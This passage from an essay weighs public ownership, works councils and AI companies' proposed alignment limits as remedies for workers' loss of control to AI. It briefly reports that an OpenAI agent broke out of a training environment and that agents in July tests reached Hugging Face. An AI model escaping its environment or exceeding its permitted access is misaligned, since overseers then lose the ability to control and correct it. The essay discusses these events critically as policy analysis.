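Switzerland has tried a different kind of public ownership. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released a language model, Apertus, along with its training data and the method for building it. Anyone may copy and change it. Translators in a cooperative could run their own copy, adapt it to their work and vote on how to use it, and no company could cut off their access. They would no longer depend on an outside owner for that tool, and such dependence is a large part of what Marx meant by the power of the product.

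But Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, and customers may prefer translators who use those. The Swiss public also can't fully control Apertus, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

Workers can also gain some control without owning anything. In Germany, employees elect works councils, and an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A law of June 2021 also lets councils bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI.

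At the parcel company, a council like this could refuse to let the agents time every stop until the board accepted a limit. This addresses Marx's second form of alienation, people's relation to their own work, more directly than a dividend does. A council could also have spoken for the Amazon packers whom nobody asked about the robots. But it wouldn't own the vans or share in the profits, and self-employed drivers couldn't vote in its elections.

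### Alignment, oversight and limits

Other proposals are about alignment, or whether AI systems will do what people want. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mostly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

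The delay could give people time to find faults before a model helps to build its successor. But a company sets these rules for itself and can change them. Even perfect alignment would leave all four of Marx's forms of alienation in place. The rater would still own none of her ratings, and obedient agents would cut the driver's pay if the board asked. Alignment would keep people from having to live under decisions that no human made or can reverse, a harm that Marx didn't consider.

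OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a further safeguard on the same day, warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, they ask AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

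They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two men don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if a company didn't. The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) is blunter, calling the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title.

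That is too dismissive, since a limit that moves can still stop a company that hasn't met the conditions for moving it. According to Constantin, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had broken out of a training environment, and the company says the pause made it fall behind competitors. It wants shared rules so careful companies don't fall behind. But without an outside judge, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were good enough, and would lose money by deciding they weren't.

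The measure also has a weakness, since a cap on how well models predict text doesn't limit what a company connects them to. A mediocre model that sets pay for 10,000 drivers has more power over them than a far more capable one that only answers questions about history.

### Whether to change the owners or secure control first

The parcel company shows why neither kind of remedy can replace the other. In the table, the question is who decides the driver's pay.

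| | People can overrule the agents | Nobody can overrule the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders own the company | The shareholders' board | The agents |
| The public owns the company | The public's representatives | The agents |

Changing the owners doesn't help the driver if nobody can overrule the agents. Taxpayers would hold the shares, but the agents would still set her pay. If people can overrule the agents but the shareholders stay in charge, better control makes the board's orders more effective, and the agents will pay her as little as the board likes.

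Altman, Brockman and Amodei prioritize control, and their plans would leave their companies' current owners in place. Garzón and Dillow, who see AI as a tool in the hands of a few capitalists, put ownership first. Sanders wants the public to have both the profits and the power to slow AI down. Villarreal takes seriously both the dangers of general intelligence and the class struggle he expects it to bring.

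A good argument for starting with control is that people can correct a mistake about ownership later, as long as they can still switch the system off. A country that leaves its AI companies in private hands this year can tax or nationalize them in ten years, but it can't vote to take back power from a system that no one can control anymore.

The argument depends on the country still being able to act against the owners in ten years. If obedient AI does the work, and perhaps the policing too, voters and workers will have lost most of their leverage, and a small group of owners could become as hard to remove as a disobedient machine. Waiting is therefore risky whether the threat comes from the owners or from a machine. Losing control to a machine might be harder to reverse, but the owners already have their power.

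The two remedies also affect each other. Anyone who can order a company to stop training a model has some of an owner's power, even without owning shares. If the company holds that authority, control depends on people who profit from continuing, and if Sanders's commission holds it, on people who have to justify a smaller dividend. An independent inspectorate with no stake in the companies would have less reason to ignore problems, and governments could set one up before settling who should own AI.

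With enough access and staff, such inspectors might have stopped OpenAI's July tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. But they would have no authority over what the parcel company pays its driver. To influence her pay, she would need a works council with a say over it, or enough other income to turn the job down.
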